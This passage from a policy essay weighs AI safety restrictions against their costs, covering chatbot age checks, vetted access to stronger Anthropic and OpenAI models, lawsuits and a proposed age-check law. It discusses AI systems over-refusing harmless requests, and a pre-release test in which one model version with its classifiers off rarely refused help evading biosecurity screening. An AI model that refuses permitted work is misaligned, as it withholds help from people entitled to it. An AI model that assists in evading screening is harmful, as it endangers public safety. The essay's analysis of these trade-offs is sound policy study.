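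A federal proposal would be harsher. In one of Techdirt's *Kosa stories*, Joe Mullin of EFF objects that parts of a child safety package apply whenever a company "knows or should have known" that a user is a minor. As an invented example, a company might lose $20 on average when it wrongly puts an adult in teen mode, and $25,000 when a court decides that it should have recognised a child. The removal formula then gives a threshold of about 1 in 1,250, so the company should restrict anyone it isn't at least 99.92% sure is an adult. The House passed its package by 267 votes to 117 in June (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). A Senate committee later advanced rival bills, some of which cover chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

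TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that adults have been placed in ChatGPT's teen mode by mistake. Their complaints show that errors happen, but not how often. Mullin cites research that age-estimation systems fail more often for people of colour, disabled people, and trans and nonbinary people. A trans escort might therefore be more likely to fail a face scan and more reluctant to upload a document with her legal name, though nobody has surveyed sex workers about this. An escort wrongly placed in teen mode may not lose much, because the restrictions OpenAI lists for teenagers include sexual role-play and graphic violence but not health or safety advice.

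Age checks also miss some children. Once someone has verified an account, OpenAI stops predicting the user's age, so a 14-year-old who borrows a parent's verified account will get the adult version until the parent notices.

### Verified access to biology and cybersecurity help

Anthropic now offers one model with two levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, released on September 1 (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026), but it passes many questions about virology, drug development and hacking to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is for people Anthropic has vetted. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, only some US organisations could use it at launch, but the company planned to admit more, including partners abroad. OpenAI announced a similar programme in May for vetted developers and US government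 partners (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*).

The US government has restricted access too. In June the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline days after launching them. Anthropic has since restored access to its models. Later in June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI objected to this becoming "the long-term default".

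Nationality and employer are proxies for trustworthiness, and they can be wrong in the same way a word list can. A vaccine researcher in Nairobi or a biologist between jobs may be harmless and still not qualify. The restrictions on such people are documented, but there is no record of how many applied or what research they had to abandon.

The proxies can also miss people who may pose a risk. In September Anthropic described five cases in which it had blocked people whose work could support biological weapons, and all of them were working scientists. It had found about 35 potentially worrying research efforts in 30 days, according to McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. Anthropic admitted that it couldn't be certain whether the scientists intended harm. A university address would not have set them apart from their colleagues.

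In cybersecurity, safety rules may leave the people who defend small organisations exposed. If attackers can get equally good help elsewhere, a rural hospital with one computer technician needs the strongest model at least as much as a bank does, but is less likely to apply for special access. This too is conjecture, and Anthropic has reduced the problem by letting Fable 5.1 look for weaknesses in software, though not write programs that exploit them. Users of its coding tool should also see about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards.

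A biologist whose request is blocked still gets an answer from a weaker but capable model, whereas an escort who lost Backpage had to start again on another site.

### Liability for harm to users

Families have begun to sue AI companies over harm to children. Character.AI and Google settled several lawsuits about their chatbots, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that his conversations with ChatGPT caused his death. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's bill in the state Assembly, cited the case as a reason to regulate.

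The families are in a similar position to the trafficking victims who sued Backpage. An earlier version of New York's bill would have let individuals sue for damages, according to BillTrack50, but the final law leaves enforcement to the attorney general. Families can still try to sue under other laws. If those claims fail and the attorney general doesn't act, teenagers in danger will have too little protection.

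Companies could respond to lawsuits as Craigslist did, by closing off a whole subject. An adult who wants to talk about suicidal thoughts might then get only a telephone number. Mullin gives the example of a 15-year-old worried about a friend's drinking. There seems to be no study of whether chatbots refuse more such questions after a lawsuit, so the prediction rests mainly on what happened after FOSTA.

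Lawmakers can make refusal less attractive to companies. California's new law requires chatbot companies that allow child users to refer those children to crisis services. If a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Simply ending the conversation would not meet that duty. FOSTA imposed no similar duty, so websites could delete an escort's safety advice without breaking the law.

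### When blocking almost everyone can be right

The formula B / (B + L) explained Craigslist's decision using the company's own gains and losses. To judge whether a block is right for society, we can instead define B as the harm from wrongly blocking one harmless request, and L as the expected harm from answering one malicious request.

Suppose that a biologist who gets the weaker model loses $100 worth of time. Suppose also that an attack with an engineered germ would kill 10,000 people. At $10 million per life, a figure in the range that American regulators use, that is $100 billion of harm. One answer doesn't cause an attack by itself, so assume that it raises the chance of one by 1 in 10,000. L is then $10 million, and the threshold is:

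100 / (100 + 10,000,000) ≈ 1 in 100,000

If 20 requests in a million are malicious, the probability of 1 in 50,000 is above the threshold. Blocking all one million would cost about $100 million and prevent $200 million of expected harm, so blocking would be right even though more than 99.99% of the blocks would be false positives. That share of false positives would be indefensible in a system that closes escorts' accounts. If each wrong block cost $5,000, as a lost advertisement did in the earlier example, the threshold would be about 1 in 2,000 and blocking everyone would be a serious mistake.

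The result also depends on what else the attackers could use. If they could get three-quarters of the same help from a downloadable model, the block would prevent only $50 million of harm, half of what it costs. Partly for this reason, Anthropic tries to stop competitors from training on its models' answers to copy the models' abilities, since competitors could release the copies without adequate safeguards.

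A better classifier is still worth having. If it blocked 150,000 requests and still caught all 20 malicious ones, the cost would fall from $100 million to $15 million. Anthropic's early block was therefore defensible as a temporary measure, since the company wanted to release the model for other purposes while it improved the classifier.

This reasoning is dangerous because anyone can justify any restriction by imagining a large enough disaster. The probabilities need evidence, preferably from someone other than the company or its critics. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, had early access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and found that one early version, with its separate classifiers turned off, rarely refused to help evade screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The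 versions with full safeguards had refused throughout.

Tests like these can show that a model is dangerous without its safeguards, but not how many people would misuse it. No comparable evidence supports a catastrophic estimate for sexual content, and answering an escort's question about a client's references can't kill thousands of people. Missing one trafficked child is terrible and may also justify a low threshold for blocking, but only if the block protects that child.

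### Six safeguards and what they cost

Lawmakers can reduce over-restriction most easily by defining the harm narrowly before a rule takes effect. Anthropic's rewritten classifier shows that more precise rules can let through many harmless requests. The D.C. Circuit narrowed FOSTA too late to change the major platforms' behaviour. But narrow definitions leave gaps, as Minnesota's ban on nudify tools does.

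Companies should also publish how often they are wrong for different groups, because an overall error rate can hide a much higher one for trans women, for example. The evidence that publication improves systems is thin, though SecureBio's test shows that a company may fix a fault quickly once an outsider finds it. Measuring group rates is expensive and requires sensitive information. New York's law makes this harder by requiring companies to delete age-check data immediately and use it for nothing else. That protects an escort's identity but prevents the company from checking later whose age it got wrong.

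The usual objection to publishing error rates, that they help people evade the rules, is partly right. If a company reveals that it fails to identify 30% of minors who chat about mortgages, teenagers will start chatting about mortgages. But learning that the company wrongly restricts 8% of disabled adults gives a teenager almost nothing to exploit. Companies could therefore publish how often they wrongly block people in each group, and show the detailed figures on missed cases only to regulators and outside testers. In biology, even an overall miss rate may encourage an attacker to keep trying, so more secrecy is reasonable there.

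Telling people when a safeguard has restricted them lets them challenge mistakes, and Anthropic and OpenAI have shown that this is practical even for sensitive safeguards. But it also gives attackers feedback each time they fail. Human review of appeals is more expensive and works only if the reviewer can overrule the automated decision. A right of appeal can be worth little, as the Stud's failed appeal to Instagram shows.

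Protecting companies that comply in good faith makes them less likely to remove too much out of fear. The best evidence is indirect: companies cut sexual content after Congress weakened Section 230. But the protection can harm victims, because a company might buy the cheapest age check, ignore its failures and claim good faith. A company should therefore lose the protection if it keeps using a method that has failed independent tests.

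Researchers need data from before a rule starts, which they lacked for FOSTA. But waiting to collect it delays protection for people who need it now. California's law happens to leave time to collect this data, because most of its requirements start six months after it takes effect in January 2027. New York's law left only nine weeks between signature and the start date in its text.

An expiry date forces lawmakers to look at a law's results. FOSTA has no expiry date, and New York's chatbot law has neither an expiry date nor a review date. There is little evidence that expiry dates produce better laws, and a deadlocked legislature could let a useful law lapse. Expiry dates also shouldn't come too soon. eBay banned most sexual material in May 2021, and *The Impact of a Bad [Flawed] Internet Law* links the ban to the legal climate after FOSTA. If that is right, a review two years after FOSTA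 passed would have missed the ban.

### A worked age-check rule

Suppose a state wants to keep chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having sexual conversations with minors. Its rule would list those two harms and exempt advice on health, safety and the law. A trafficked 15-year-old could then still get advice on how to escape her exploiter, and an adult mistaken for a teenager could still get advice on how to screen a client.

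The legislature would pass the rule in early 2027, and it would take effect on January 1, 2028. In the six months before it takes effect, researchers would survey 2,000 teenagers in the state and 2,000 in a similar state without such a rule. They would also test the companies' systems on volunteers whose ages they know, including 1,000 adults from each group that age checks may misjudge, such as trans people, disabled people and sex workers. An outside auditor would mix the volunteers' accounts and keep the list of who belongs to which group, so that no company learns which users do sex work.

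The researchers would repeat all of this before a review on July 1, 2029. The rule would have to meet four conditions:

| Measure | Condition |
|---|---|
| Minors whom the system treats as adults | At most 10% |
| Adults whom the system treats as minors | At most 5% overall and 8% in any tested group |
| Wrongly restricted adults who regain full access within three days without a government ID | At least 90% |
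| Teenagers who recently had a sexual or self-harm conversation with a chatbot | At least a quarter fewer than before, compared with the other state |

These limits are judgements, and they still allow many mistakes. If a chatbot has a million users in the state and 100,000 of them are minors, the company could still comply while treating 10,000 minors as adults and 45,000 adults as minors. At least 40,500 of those adults would have to get full access back within three days. The other 4,500 could ask for a human review, and at 15 minutes each, those reviews would take about 1,125 hours. The company would also owe $50 to every adult still waiting after three days, so that wrongly restricting people would cost it money.

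A company that used an approved method and published its results would face no penalty for individual mistakes. It would be penalized if it skipped the checks or kept using a method for six months after the auditor found that the method broke one of the limits.

The survey is large enough to detect the intended effect. If the share of teenagers having such conversations fell from 20% before the rule to 15% afterwards, while the other state stayed at 20%, the five-percentage-point drop would exceed the margin of error of about 3.5 points. A comparison state may be harder to find because many legislatures are considering chatbot bills.

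Lawmakers should repeal the rule if the systems identify minors accurately but teenagers have as many harmful conversations as before. That would suggest teenagers had moved to chatbots that don't check ages or had borrowed adults' accounts, and the state would be checking everyone's age without any benefit. If harmful conversations became rarer but the error rate for trans adults stayed above 8%, it would be better to keep the rule and ban the method that causes those errors.

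Otherwise the rule would expire on January 1, 2031, unless the legislature renewed it. Parents might fear that an unrelated political fight would end a rule that works, so the rule could continue for one extra year if it had met all four conditions. The Business Council of New York State, which opposed New York's bill in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, would probably still object that every adult has to pass a check. It also warned that companies might withdraw tools that poorer students use instead of private tutors. The review could test that warning too if the first survey asked teenagers which chatbots they use for homework.
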